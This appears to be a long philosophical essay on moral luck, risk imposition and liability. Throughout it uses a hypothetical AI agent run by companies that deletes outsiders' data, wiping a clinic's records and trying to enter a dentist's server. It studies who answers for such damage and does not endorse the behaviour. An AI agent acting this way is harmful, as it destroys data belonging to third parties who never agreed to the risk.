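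He is right about that, but it does not follow that the first board behaved worse. Suppose investigators find that they mixed up the logs, and that the second company's agent wiped the clinic's server. The clinic should now take its complaint to the second company. But nobody has learned anything new about how either board treated outsiders, so it would be strange to think better of the first board and worse of the second. The damage affects what a company has to answer for and to whom, but how much blame its directors deserve depends on the decision they made.

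### Owning the loss

Still, it would be disturbing if the first company treated the clinic's loss as something it had no part in. Wolf builds her account on a similar reaction. She compares two truck drivers who have neglected their brakes equally, raising each one's risk of an accident by ten percent. One kills a child. He has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and feels he must do something for the child's family. The other gets home safely, reads about the accident in the morning paper and has his brakes fixed at once, but otherwise carries on as usual.

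If the two drivers are equally to blame, it seems that they should blame themselves equally, but Wolf cannot find an amount of self-blame that would suit both. We would be appalled if the driver who killed the child reacted as calmly as the lucky driver, and we would worry about the lucky driver's mental health if he had the other's nightmares. Yet friends of the unlucky driver would be right to tell him that his fault was small and that luck played a large part. Wolf therefore keeps the view that the drivers deserve equal blame, but thinks that it leaves something out. She describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even those for which one is not strictly to blame. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires.

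Critics have objected that people do not just want the unlucky driver to blame himself more, but think he deserves it. The comparison with generosity also has limits. The clinic may hope that the first company will send engineers to rebuild its appointment list, but it can demand an explanation. A company that ran the agent for a good reason and took every precaution could show Wolf's virtue, but one that ran it to save wages would first have to meet its obligations.

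Wolf's lucky driver is a good model for the second company. He sees that he could easily have killed someone and has his brakes fixed that morning, though he does not need to behave as though he had killed someone. When the second company reads about the clinic, it should stop the agent or cut it off from outside machines. If it carries on as before, it is making a new decision, and it has even less excuse for this one than for the first.

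### Whether the dentist has a complaint

The second company is answerable for its decision, but it is less clear whether it wronged anyone. Suppose the dentist never hears about the agent, so never worries about it, and loses no records or money. What could the dentist complain about?

In *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003), the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argues that exposing people to a risk harms them whether or not they are later injured. She thinks people have an interest in avoiding risk itself, separate from their interest in avoiding injury. Lottery tickets give this view some support. A ticket is worth something before the draw even if it turns out to lose, so it seems a chance of loss should count as a harm even if the loss never comes.

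Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, denies that risk is a harm in itself. One difficulty he raises is that a probability often describes how frequently something happens in a group of cases, and any one person belongs to many groups. The dentist belongs both to the group of small businesses with a server within the agent's reach, which were in real danger, and to the group whose servers were off on the one night the agent attacked, which were in none. If the size of the risk depends on which group we pick, it is hard to see how the risk could be a fact about the dentist's life that made it go worse. People who know about a danger may suffer fear or pay for precautions, but these are ordinary harms caused by knowing about it.

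The ignorant dentist is a hard case for Finkelstein. The owner of a lottery ticket can sell it before the draw, but the dentist could do nothing with the risk, which had gone by the end of the year. Finkelstein could point out that anyone who cared about the dentist would have paid to remove the danger in January. Perry can agree, because a danger that may lead to an injury is worth removing even if it is not itself a harm.

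John Oberdiek's account in *Imposing Risk* (2017) handles this case better. He argues that imposing a risk on people can reduce their autonomy by taking away safe options. He compares it to laying a trap, which leaves someone with one fewer safe path even if they never step on it. While the second company's agent was running, the dentist had no safe way to keep that server online, whether or not the dentist knew it.

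The option was not safe merely because the dentist kept the server online and nothing happened, just as a field with a buried mine is not a safe path for a walker who happens to miss it. It is harder to explain why losing an option matters to people who don't know they have lost it and would not have acted differently. John Locke gives the example of a man locked in a room who enjoys the company and never tries the door because he has no wish to leave. He stays willingly, but whoever locked the door took away his freedom to go.

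Oberdiek's account still needs a limit. Every careful driver makes the road a little less safe for pedestrians, but few people think that doing so wrongs the pedestrians. So a lost option can be at most part of why imposing a risk wrongs someone. The rest must depend on how serious the risk was and whether there was a good enough reason for it.

People can also wrong someone without doing any harm. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagines a stranger who lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves everything as he found it. You are no worse off and may never find out, but he has treated your home as his to use. The second company did not use the dentist's server, so the cases are not quite alike. But it did risk the dentist's data to save itself money, and if the dentist ever learns of this, the dentist could reasonably ask why the company thought it could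 do that. Whether the company wronged the dentist should not depend on whether the dentist finds out, because companies could then avoid wronging people by keeping the danger secret.

The second company deserves blame for making an unjustified decision even if Perry is right that it has harmed nobody. Whether anyone should receive money for a near miss is a separate question.

### What ten safe runs show

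The second company might also accept that luck cannot excuse a bad decision, but argue that a year without damage shows the danger was small. The strength of this evidence depends on how often a more dangerous agent would have had the same record.

Suppose an operator uses its agent for separate jobs. After the trials, its engineers have two explanations for the harmful behaviour and think them equally likely. The agent's chance of doing damage on each run is 1% under one explanation and 5% under the other, so they estimate a 3% chance for the next run. The agent then completes ten runs without doing damage.

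An agent with a 1% risk would get through ten runs safely about 90% of the time (0.99^10), and an agent with a 5% risk about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The engineers initially thought the two explanations equally likely, so after ten safe runs the probability that the risk is 5% is 0.60 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60), or about 40%. Their estimate of the risk on the next run has fallen only from 3% to about 2.6%.

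A single safe run lowers the probability of the 5% explanation only from 50% to about 49%, because even the more dangerous agent causes no damage in 95 runs out of 100. A single run that does damage raises it to about 83%, because the more dangerous agent is five times as likely to cause damage. When dangers are rare, an operator can therefore learn far more from one accident than from one safe run.

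The agent would need 72 safe runs in a row to bring the probability that it has a 5% risk of doing damage per run below 5%. But even an agent with a 1% risk per run is slightly more likely than not to do damage at least once in 72 runs. If the operator collects this evidence while the agent can reach other people's machines, the experiment puts those people at risk. Running the agent on a closed copy of the network avoids this, though the results are less reliable the more the copy differs from the real network.

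Counting safe runs also loses information. The night in June when the second company's agent tried to enter the dentist's server would count as a safe run, although it should make the engineers more worried. They would learn of the attempt only if somebody read the logs after a run in which nothing seemed to go wrong.

### Reviewing the decision

Even a very long safe record would not justify the original decision, because the second board did not have that record when it first switched the agent on. If thousands of runs eventually showed that the agent was nearly harmless, the board could rely on that evidence when it next decided whether to run the agent.

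Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, argues that we should judge an act by what the person knew and could reasonably believe at the time. He also thinks people have a duty to find things out, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise, so a board that knew little because it had asked few questions would fail this standard. He describes the case of the drowned baby as negligence multiplied by disaster, and the case where the baby survives as the same negligence multiplied by nothing much.

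We already judge some decisions this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Enoch's example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. Whether she chose sensibly depends on what she knew about her players, not on whether the ball went in.

Fair reviewers would therefore ask both boards the same questions. What had the trials shown, and what else should the board have found out? Could it have kept its staff or cut the agent off from outside machines? Why did it think the savings were worth the danger to other people? Kneer and Machery's results suggest that reviewers should write down their answers before anyone tells them what the agent did, since news of the damage would probably make the first board look more careless than the second. Companies would also have to review some of the runs that went well, because otherwise a board that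 takes bad risks will hear nothing about it until there is an accident.

Reviewers can still take the result into account. Suppose a company had put the chance of damage at one in a million a day, and its agent wiped a server in the first week. By the company's own estimate, the chance of that was about 7 in a million. The estimate is far more likely to have been wrong, so the reviewers should find out how the company made it and base their verdict on that. They may find a careless mistake, or a careful estimate that missed something nobody could have known.

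Rosebury adds that people should be especially suspicious of arguments that clear them of blame, because they have an interest in believing them. The second company's directors would like to keep the savings and still think well of themselves, so they should ask someone else to carry out the review.

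## When the risk may be run, and what is owed if damage follows

A critic may object that if this argument makes it always wrong to endanger others knowingly, it makes nearly everything wrong. Every driver knows that a car can kill someone, every surgeon knows that an operation can go wrong, and the managers of a power station know that it may harm people who live nearby. Keating (2006), in *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck*, accepts that nobody could do anything under a complete ban, because every action puts others in some danger, however slight. But people also need security against injury, and one person's freedom to take risks reduces another's security. Keating thinks the law of accidents has to reconcile freedom and security on fair terms.

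The argument survives the objection because it allows operators to take risks. It concludes only that they must answer for the damage, and sometimes they will have a good answer. Adams (2014) observes in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that it is often right to risk a result that it would be wrong to choose. People may drive to work knowing that they might hit a pedestrian, though they may not run one over to get there on time. We therefore need a way to tell which risks are acceptable and what people owe if an acceptable risk ends in damage.

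### Whether the benefits outweigh the danger

Under the simplest test, people may run a risk if the expected benefit is greater than the expected damage. Suppose the agent saves the company $3,000 a day, and each day there is a 1 in 200 chance of an incident that would cost an outsider $400,000. The expected damage is $2,000 a day, so the company may run the agent. If an incident would cost $800,000, the expected damage would be $4,000 a day, and the company should keep its human staff.

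The American judge Learned Hand applied a similar idea to precautions in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his formula, an owner is negligent for leaving out a precaution that would have cost less than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. Blocking the agent's access to outside machines might slow the work and cost the company $500 a day, but prevent nearly all of the $2,000 in expected damage. The company would then be negligent if it left access open, even though the agent's benefits would still exceed the damage.

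This test can rule out pointless dangers, but it adds up gains and losses as if they all belonged to one person. Keating gives the examples of risking death to climb Everest and accepting a higher risk of cancer to do groundbreaking medical research. These choices may be rational for the people who make them, but imposing the same dangers on others, who have their own lives to lead and may not care about the goal, could still be unreasonable. In the clinic example, the benefits exceed the expected damage by $1,000 a day, but the clinic gets none of that money.

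The company also chooses the figures. If it relied on the engineer who put the chance of an incident at 1 in 20,000, the expected damage would fall to $20 a day. The directors will keep the savings, so they are not the best people to decide which engineer is right.

### Whether the people at risk agreed

A surgeon normally may not perform even a very beneficial operation on a patient who refuses it. Perhaps the company should likewise get the consent of the people it endangers. It could ask its own customers, and those who agreed would have little reason to complain about the risk they accepted. But it cannot ask everyone whose computer the agent might reach. If one refusal were enough to stop it, nobody could drive under the same rule, because some pedestrian would always object.

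Consent also requires information, and the company could tell the clinic only that its agent sometimes deletes outsiders' data for unknown reasons. The clinic could accept that risk, as volunteers in the first trial of a drug accept unknown side effects, but it would probably want something in return. Connecting its server to the internet does not count as consent, though the company might claim it does, just as people who walk along a road do not agree to be hit by a drunk driver even though they know that some drivers are drunk.

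Because actual consent is hard to get, some philosophers, including Keating, ask instead which rules people could reasonably reject. The clinic could reasonably reject a rule that let companies endanger its records just to save wages. It would have less reason to reject a rule that let a company run the agent to keep ambulances moving, provided the company took every practical precaution and paid for any damage. Whether the clinic could reasonably object depends largely on what it gets in exchange for the risk.

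### Whether the exchange is fair

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Others may override that right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Road traffic may pass this test, at least where the roads are reasonably safe. A pedestrian faces some danger from cars, but she also benefits from ambulances and delivery vans, and she may drive under the same rules as everyone else.

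The company's agent fails the test because the clinic gets nothing from it. The company would have a better case if clinics and other businesses commonly ran such agents under the same rules, because the clinic would then save on wages too. Even then, the exchange might be unfair, because a clinic that runs one agent for an hour each night creates far less danger than a company that runs a thousand all day. In a 2007 article with Hélène Hermansson, Hansson recommended asking who decides on a risk, as well as who faces it and who benefits, and here the company alone decides.

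The American legal scholar George Fletcher applied a similar idea to compensation in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that victims have a right to compensation if the risk that harmed them was greater in degree and different in kind from the risks they imposed on the person who harmed them. Two pilots flying near each other impose the same risk of collision, so neither should have to pay unless at fault. A pilot whose plane falls on a house should pay even if not at fault, because the people in the house posed no comparable danger to the pilot.

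On Fletcher's view, the company has to pay because its agent adds a much greater danger than the ordinary ones organisations impose on each other, which cancel out. The company might reply that the clinic endangered others too, since its weak password let an intruder use its server for attacks. But this is an ordinary danger, which most organisations with a server create to some degree, including the company.

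Reciprocity alone doesn't make a risk acceptable. If two companies released equally dangerous agents onto each other's networks, neither could complain of unequal treatment by the other, but both would still have to justify the danger to the clinic.

### If someone else would run the system anyway

If the company keeps its human staff instead of running an agent on its own network, there will be one fewer agent that might attack the clinic. So it can't argue, as operators sometimes do, that refusing would make no difference because someone else would run the system. Its agent adds risk even if other companies already run their own. Suppose ten companies each run one such agent, and each agent has an independent 1 in 200 chance of damaging an outsider's data on any day. The chance that at least one does so is about 4.9% a day, and an eleventh agent raises it to about 5.4%.

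The defence is stronger when another operator would take the first one's place. A city may plan to hire one firm to run an agent on its traffic system. If that firm declines and a rival runs the same agent in the same way, refusing makes nobody safer. Bernard Williams discussed a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. A utilitarian would say that George should accept, but Williams thought this ignored people's special responsibility for what they themselves do.

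Even if the utilitarian is right about whether to take the contract, the company is still responsible for what happens under it. If the agent wipes the clinic's records, it would be absurd to send the clinic to the rival, because the company ran the agent and received the fee. If the company could excuse itself by saying that the rival would otherwise have taken the contract, the rival could have used the same excuse had it won, and nobody would have to answer for a danger that one of them had freely chosen to create.

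The company has a better argument if the rival would have been more careless. By taking the contract and putting the agent behind a strong barrier, it may prevent damage that the rival would have caused. To rely on this argument, it needs good evidence that the rival would have taken its place, and that its own precautions are better and will remain so when they become expensive. It must also show that the rival won't run an agent somewhere else. An AI developer who says that a less careful competitor would otherwise build the same model must meet the same conditions. If the competitor builds its model anyway, there will be two dangerous models instead of one.

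### The hiker's cabin and the storm at the dock

Suppose the company ran its agent to keep the ambulance network working and took every practical precaution, but the clinic still lost its records. The company might seem to owe nothing, since it did nothing wrong.

Joel Feinberg's best-known example, from a 1978 article on euthanasia and the right to life, is a hiker caught in a sudden blizzard in the mountains. The hiker finds a locked cabin, breaks in through a window, and stays for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone would say he should have frozen to death outside, but most people think he should pay for the food, the furniture and the window. Feinberg concluded that the hiker was justified in infringing the owner's rights, but owed compensation because he had infringed them.

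The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar result in *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910). A steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore out or broke. The wind and waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but held that the shipowner had to pay because it had deliberately saved its ship at the dock owner's expense. A dissenting judge thought the dock owner had accepted this danger by agreeing to let ships moor there. The clinic made no such agreement with the company, so that reason would not apply to it.

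In *Ploof v Putnam*, decided two years earlier by the Supreme Court of Vermont, a family sailing on Lake Champlain tied up at a private dock to escape a storm, and the dock owner's employee untied their boat. The storm wrecked the boat and injured the family. The court held that the owner would be liable if the family proved these facts, because the family had been entitled to moor there. Together, the two cases show that people may sometimes have a right to use another person's property in an emergency and still have to pay for the damage.

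The company's position differs in two ways. The hiker and the ship's crew knew they were damaging someone's property, while the company only risked doing so. They also benefited from the property itself, since the furniture kept the hiker warm and the dock held the ship. The company gained nothing from the clinic's records or their deletion. An opponent could say that the hiker and the shipowner merely had to pay for what they used. To show that the company also owes compensation, we need a reason why someone who benefits from taking a risk should bear any loss that results.

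### Acting as a bet

Tony Honoré (1998) gives such a reason in *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*. Honoré was an Oxford legal scholar who had written a book on causation with Hart. His argument, which he first developed in a 1988 article, has four steps.

1. People decide what to do without knowing for certain how things will turn out, so acting is partly a bet.
2. When things turn out well, they take the credit and keep the benefit, even if they were lucky.
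3. It would be unfair to claim the good results and disown the bad ones.
4. So they must also accept the discredit and the loss when things turn out badly.

Some decisions are obviously bets. When Neville Chamberlain signed the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938, he knew people would judge him by what followed. Honoré thinks ordinary actions are bets too, though we seldom notice. A business manager gets credit when the market happens to move in the firm's favour, so she can't reasonably refuse all responsibility when it moves against it. Honoré calls this "taking the rough with the smooth". People who control a situation from which they may gain or lose are entitled to the gains but must accept the risk of the losses.

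According to Zellentin's *Outcome Responsibility* (2018), an action with an unexpected result is a bet in this sense only if the person could find out what might go wrong and ought to consider it before acting. A woman waiting at traffic lights in an old-fashioned dress isn't betting that no driver will mistake her for a lost love and crash. But in an example from the philosopher David Miller, a man who takes reasonable care with a bonfire and still burns down his neighbour's shed has made a bet and lost it. The company's decision is an even clearer bet, because its engineers had seen what could go wrong.

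Step 4 does not show exactly what someone has to do after losing the bet. Honoré says people who cause harm blamelessly should acknowledge it and try to put it right, and that sometimes an apology is enough. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* similarly distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from having to compensate anyone for it. Honoré thinks a legal duty to pay requires something more, which may be fault or the activity's special risk of causing the kind of harm that occurred. The company's agent carried such a risk even if the company took every precaution. The company also took its winnings in money, so it is harder to argue that it owes only an apology if it loses.

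### When outsiders never joined the bet

Honoré thought that holding people to their bets is fair only under three conditions, which Zellentin quotes. The system for holding them responsible must be impartial, applying the same rules to everyone; reciprocal, letting people gain from their good results as well as bear their bad ones; and, over a period, beneficial to them.

The company has little reason to complain under the first two conditions. It keeps the savings while the agent works well, and the clinic would have to follow the same rule if it ran an agent of its own. The clinic never joined this bet, which strengthens the case for charging the company. If the company could leave the loss with the clinic, the terms would be what Adams calls "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose". Adams points out that such terms are unfair even if nobody loses on heads. In a year without damage, the company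 would gain and the clinic would lose nothing, but the clinic would still be facing a gamble it could never win.

A promise to pay for losses does not entitle the company to make the bet. A man who takes his neighbour's car without asking has done wrong even if he leaves its full price on the doorstep. Compensation also comes too late for patients who missed their treatment while the clinic was rebuilding its appointment list. Adams is wary of the betting comparison partly because forcing people to make large bets can be unjust even at fair odds. The company chose to bet and forced the clinic to take part, so it needs a good reason to run the agent and a plan to pay for the damage.

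The third condition is harder to meet when a single loss could be enormous. With the earlier figures, the agent would save about $3.3 million over three years and cause expected damage of about $2.2 million, so the company could pay for an average run of incidents and still come out ahead. But if the agent wiped the records of every hospital in a region and caused $500 million in damage, paying for it would take more than 450 years of savings. If the company objected that the rule was ruinous rather than beneficial, that would be a good reason for it not to take such a risk, but not a reason for the hospitals to bear the loss.

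Honoré also considers people who fail more often than they succeed, for whom being responsible for bad outcomes as well as good ones looks like a bad bargain. He replies that they still benefit when others are responsible for harming them, and that most of them want to be treated as responsible people. Zellentin reports that Stephen Perry has questioned whether that wish can justify a general practice. The objection matters less for the company because it can go back to employing people if it can't run the agent without causing damage, whereas a clumsy person can't avoid acting altogether.

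### Duties to try and duties to succeed

Even if the company did everything it reasonably could, it may not have fulfilled its duty to the clinic, and so may still have something to make up for. Gardner (2001), in *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, distinguishes duties to succeed from duties to try. The duty not to injure anyone is a duty to succeed. A drunk driver who happens to meet nobody has fulfilled it despite taking no care, while someone who wraps a friend in cotton wool all day to keep them safe, and causes an unheard-of allergic reaction, has failed in it despite taking extraordinary care.

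Many everyday duties require success. Adams imagines Ed, a builder who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by August 15. Strikes, accidents and bad weather delay his suppliers, and the building is far from finished by then. Ed made no mistakes, but he owes the college an apology and an explanation, and under the contract he may also have to accept a lower price. The college needed a building and relied on Ed to deliver it. If he had promised only to do his best, the college would have known not to rely on him so heavily.

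The company made no promise to the clinic. But Adams argues that people can become responsible for results by doing something dangerous or being in charge of it. Pedestrians, for example, have to rely on drivers who never promised them anything. On this view, the company had a duty to keep the agent from damaging the clinic's data, and once the company failed, what remained of that duty was to repair the damage.

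The legal theorist Alan Brudner objects that strict liability, or liability without fault, would require people to take such extreme care of others that they had no lives of their own. Gardner thinks this misunderstands the rule, because a duty not to injure people doesn't require any particular amount of care. More care doesn't always help, either. A tightrope walker needs to be very careful, but if she practices too much on the afternoon of the performance, she may tire and fall. Similarly, if the company made its engineers approve every one of the agent's commands, they might become so tired that they missed the dangerous ones.

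Gardner also points out that even negligence depends partly on results, since a careless driver who injures nobody has not committed the tort. So people who object to strict liability because it depends on results have to explain why they accept this in negligence.

Adams's discussion of accidents at work is also relevant to the clinic's weak password. Employers commonly have to help workers who injure themselves through momentary carelessness. Adams thinks this is fair because everyone makes mistakes, and it is usually the employer's project that makes a small one so harmful. More generally, he thinks people should bear some of the loss when their activities make other people's ordinary mistakes much more harmful. The clinic should have chosen a better password, but the agent turned a common lapse into the loss of all the clinic's records.

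### The ox, the reservoir and the blasting site

The idea that people owe more for harm from a danger they knew about is very old. According to chapter 21 of the Book of Exodus, if an ox gores someone to death, the ox must be stoned, but its owner goes free. If the ox was in the habit of goring, and its owner had been warned but didn't keep it in, the owner must die too, or pay a ransom. The same distinction applies when one man's ox kills another's. Normally the two men sell the live ox and divide both the money and the dead animal. But if the owner of the live ox knew it was in the habit of goring and didn't keep it in, he must replace the dead one.

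The two owners shared the loss when nobody had reason to expect the harm, but an owner who knew his ox was dangerous bore the whole loss. This is not quite strict liability, because he was liable only if he had also failed to keep the ox in. The rule would apply to a company that read its trial report and left the agent connected to outside machines, but perhaps not to one whose agent broke through an adequate barrier.

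English judges went further in *Rylands v Fletcher*. Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill. They found old mine shafts on the site and failed to seal them properly, and in 1860 the water burst through and flooded Fletcher's mine. Rylands had not been careless himself and did not know about the shafts. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that people who bring onto their land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at their peril", meaning they must normally pay for the damage even if they were careful. The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

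Later judges limited this strict rule again. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery had seeped into the ground and contaminated a well more than a mile away. The House of Lords held that the tannery did not have to pay, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen this kind of damage when the spills occurred. The owner is therefore liable only for kinds of harm that were reasonably foreseeable, but taking care to prevent them is no defence. The owner is also not liable when a stranger causes the escape in a way the owner could not have guarded against, such as unforeseeable sabotage.

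American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting is the standard example. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors for identifying them: a high risk of harm, the likelihood that the harm will be great, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, how uncommon the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. The *Restatement (Third)* reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

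These factors explain why blasters pay for damage without fault and drivers usually don't, although cars injure far more people. Driving is so common that most people both create and face its dangers, as Fletcher's account requires. But under the condition about common use, running an opaque agent might stop counting as abnormal if thousands of companies began to do it, even if it became no less dangerous. If Fletcher's reason is the right one, liability should depend on whether people such as the clinic's staff share in the benefits, and they may get none even when many companies run the agent.

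Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity dangerous. In *Foster v Preston Mill Co.* (1954), distant blasting frightened mother minks on a farm, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the blasting company strictly liable, because blasting is considered dangerous for its flying rocks and violent shaking, not for its effect on minks. Negligence has the same limit. Giving a child a loaded gun is negligent because the child might shoot someone, so the person who gave it is not liable in negligence if the child drops it on someone's toe.

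### Whether strict liability is unfair to the careful

Strict liability can seem unfair to a careful operator. The company that ran its agent for the ambulance service took every practical precaution, but it has to pay the clinic as much as a reckless company would. Thomas Nagel thought strict liability might be useful in law but seemed irrational as a moral position.

A careful company can owe payment without deserving blame, which partly answers the objection that making it pay is unfair. Somebody has to bear the loss, and the clinic did not choose the danger, could not control the agent and gained nothing from it. Making the clinic bear the loss would therefore be less fair than making the company pay.

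Another objection to strict liability is that operators can't plan around it, because they don't find out whether they are liable until the damage happens. Gardner replies that the law can give fair warning by announcing which dangerous activities carry strict liability, so that people who don't want to accept it can avoid those activities, such as blasting. Zellentin adds that it would be unfair to invent such a rule afterwards merely because it would have been useful. The company that has read its trial report could foresee the damage, so a moral demand to repair it should not come as a surprise. But this doesn't justify a court in applying a new legal rule to the company retrospectively.

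Keating argues that strict liability can be fairer to injurers than negligence. He uses Jeremy Waldron's example of two drivers, Fate and Fortune, who glance away from the road at the same shoe sale. Fortune drives on safely, but Fate hits a motorcyclist and faces a $5 million claim that will bankrupt him. Such lapses are very common, and a 1970 American government study found that even good drivers in Washington, D.C. averaged at least nine errors in five minutes. Keating thinks accidents of this kind are a predictable result of large organised activities, so it is unfair to make whoever happens to slip bear the cost. Under what he calls enterprise liability, the cost of accidents is spread across the whole activity that causes them. The night-shift engineer who missed a warning would not be ruined, because the company would pay for the clinic's loss out of the money the agent saves.

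A careful company can also buy insurance, which turns an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. Adams thinks insurance is a legitimate way to meet the responsibility, and that responsible people make sure beforehand that they will be able to help anyone they injure. The company should therefore insure itself before it switches the agent on. If no insurer will offer enough cover at a price it can afford, it should reconsider whether it can responsibly run the agent.

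Compensation does not always have to come from the operator. New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries and, in many cases, protects those who caused them from personal liability. David Enoch worries that such a scheme may make it harder for people to take responsibility for the harm they do. Voyiakis (2020), in *Moral Luck, Responsibility, and Systems of Tort Liability*, replies that good institutions can change what responsibility individuals need to take on, just as a good safety device reduces the effort people need to make to keep others safe.

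Public payment is easiest to defend when the public benefits. An American programme dating from 1986 uses a tax on vaccines to pay for certain injuries they cause, without requiring the injured person to prove fault. Vaccination protects the whole population, so it is fair for many people to share the cost of its rare injuries. Honoré's principle supports similar treatment for the company that runs its agent to keep ambulances moving. The people who depend on the ambulances share the benefit, so they should help pay for the clinic's loss. If the company ran the agent only to save wages, it should pay for the whole loss.

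## How answerability changes the payoff of a gamble

If the company has to pay for the clinic's records, it has a reason to reconsider switching the agent on. Honoré's principle that people who keep the winnings from a bet should also bear its losses was about fairness, but it also affects which bets people make. An operator that keeps the gains and leaves the losses to others can profit from a gamble that makes people worse off overall. Having to explain itself may damage such an operator's reputation, but having to pay changes its incentives far more.

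### What an option is

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Suppose you hold an option to buy a share for $100 a year from now. If the share is then worth $110, you buy it and gain $10. If it is worth $90, you let the option lapse and lose only the fee you paid.

If the two prices are equally likely, the option pays $5 on average. Now suppose the share will be worth either $150 or $50. Its average price is still $100, but the option pays $50 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $25 on average. The holder benefits from uncertainty because bigger swings increase the possible gain without increasing the possible loss. Sellers therefore charge more for an option on a more volatile share.

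A company that runs a dangerous agent and never pays for the damage is in much the same position as the holder of an option. It keeps the savings if all goes well and pays nothing if the clinic loses its records. The clinic is like the option's seller, except that it never agreed to sell anything and received no fee.

### Taleb's advice and his complaint

Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, thinks people should look for option-like positions when they don't understand a system well. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) gives cooking as an example. Nobody can design a good hummus from chemical equations, but a cook can add a spice, taste the result and keep it or throw it away. Taleb thinks scientists discovered the first antimicrobial drugs similarly, by trying dyes without understanding much of the biology. They lost little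 when a trial failed and gained a great deal when one succeeded.

Taleb's argument relies on an inequality that Johan Jensen published in 1906. If x is the outcome of a trial, someone who can discard bad outcomes gets max(x, 0), the larger of x and 0. The average of max(x, 0) is never less than the larger of 0 and the average of x, and Taleb points out that the difference grows with uncertainty. In the share example, someone obliged to buy at $100 would gain nothing on average, but someone free to refuse gains $5 or $25.

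Taleb limits his advice to cases where errors are small or harmless. More uncertainty on a flight means delays, higher costs and perhaps a crash, with little chance of a pleasant surprise. A cook can throw away a bad batch of hummus before the guests eat it, and the company can similarly test its agent on a closed copy of the network. If the agent wipes the clinic's server, the company can still discard the agent, but that won't undo the clinic's loss.

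A person can also lose little from their own error because somebody else bears most of the loss. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) complain that corporate managers collect bonuses for good results and pay nothing back for bad ones. By their account, American managers received more than $400 billion between 2000 and 2010, while stock market investors lost up to two trillion dollars compared with holding cash or Treasury bills.

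Taleb and Sandis also show why people with such contracts may prefer a rare disaster to frequent small losses. Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 1 for every month in which her department gains 10, until its first loss, when she loses her job. Under a cautious plan, the department gains 10 in 90% of months and loses 50 in the others, an average gain of 4 a month. Under a reckless plan, it gains 10 in 99% of months and loses 2,000 in the others, an average loss of about 10 a month. She can expect 9 good months before the first loss under the cautious plan and 99 under the reckless one. She can therefore expect to earn eleven times as much from the plan that ruins the department, and her record looks excellent for years.

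This can happen even in a company that pays for all the damage it causes, because the person who decides to run the agent may collect the bonus and leave before the clinic loses its records. To prevent this, the company would have to make some of her pay depend on later results.

Taleb and Sandis propose that anyone whose action might harm others should risk some loss too, which they call having "skin in the game". Their favourite example is the Code of Hammurabi, under which a builder could be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. They call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and mention evidence that overconfident chief executives invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk. Having something to lose discourages people from gambling at others' expense, but it doesn't correct a mistaken view of the odds.

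### Three operators

The appeal of a gamble to an operator depends on how the rules assign gains and losses. Let X be the total gains minus the total losses from running a system, counting everyone it affects. An operator that keeps the gains and escapes the losses gets max(X, 0). An operator that keeps all the gains and bears all the losses gets X. An operator that bears all the losses but can gain no more than a fixed amount c gets the smaller of X and c, or min(X, c).

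Suppose c is 10. The table shows each operator's average result from two gambles. The mild gamble has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, and the wild one has an even chance of gaining or losing 100.

| The operator's position | +10 or −10 | +100 or −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps gains, escapes losses: max(X, 0) | 5 | 50 |
| Keeps gains, bears losses: X | 0 | 0 |
| Gains stop at 10, bears losses: min(X, 10) | 0 | −45 |

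Both gambles have an average payoff of 0, so neither benefits people overall. But the operator that escapes losses finds both worth taking, and values the wild one ten times as much. The operator that takes all the gains and losses has no reason to prefer one to the other. The operator with limited gains would avoid the wild gamble, because it would win only 10 but could lose 100.

Full liability therefore removes the reward for choosing a wilder gamble. It penalizes that choice only if the operator's gains are capped or shared while it bears all its losses without limit. For example, an operator that keeps half of any gain and bears every loss would average −2.5 from the mild gamble and −25 from the wild one. These figures also assume the operator cares only about averages. An operator that fears ruin would dislike the wild gamble even if it kept all the gains.

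The company is most like the operator with limited gains, because its agent can save at most the cost of having people maintain the network but could do damage worth many times that.

### When the operator cannot pay

A duty to pay for all damage deters an operator less if it doesn't have the money. Suppose a firm has a system with a 90% chance of earning it 20 and a 10% chance of doing damage of 300 to other people. Without liability, the system is worth 18 to the firm on average (0.9 × 20). If the firm must pay for all the damage, the system is worth −12 (18 − 0.1 × 300), so the firm will not run it. But if the firm has only 50 to pay with, the system is worth 13 (18 − 0.1 × 50), and the firm will run it even though the firm and other people together lose 12 on average.

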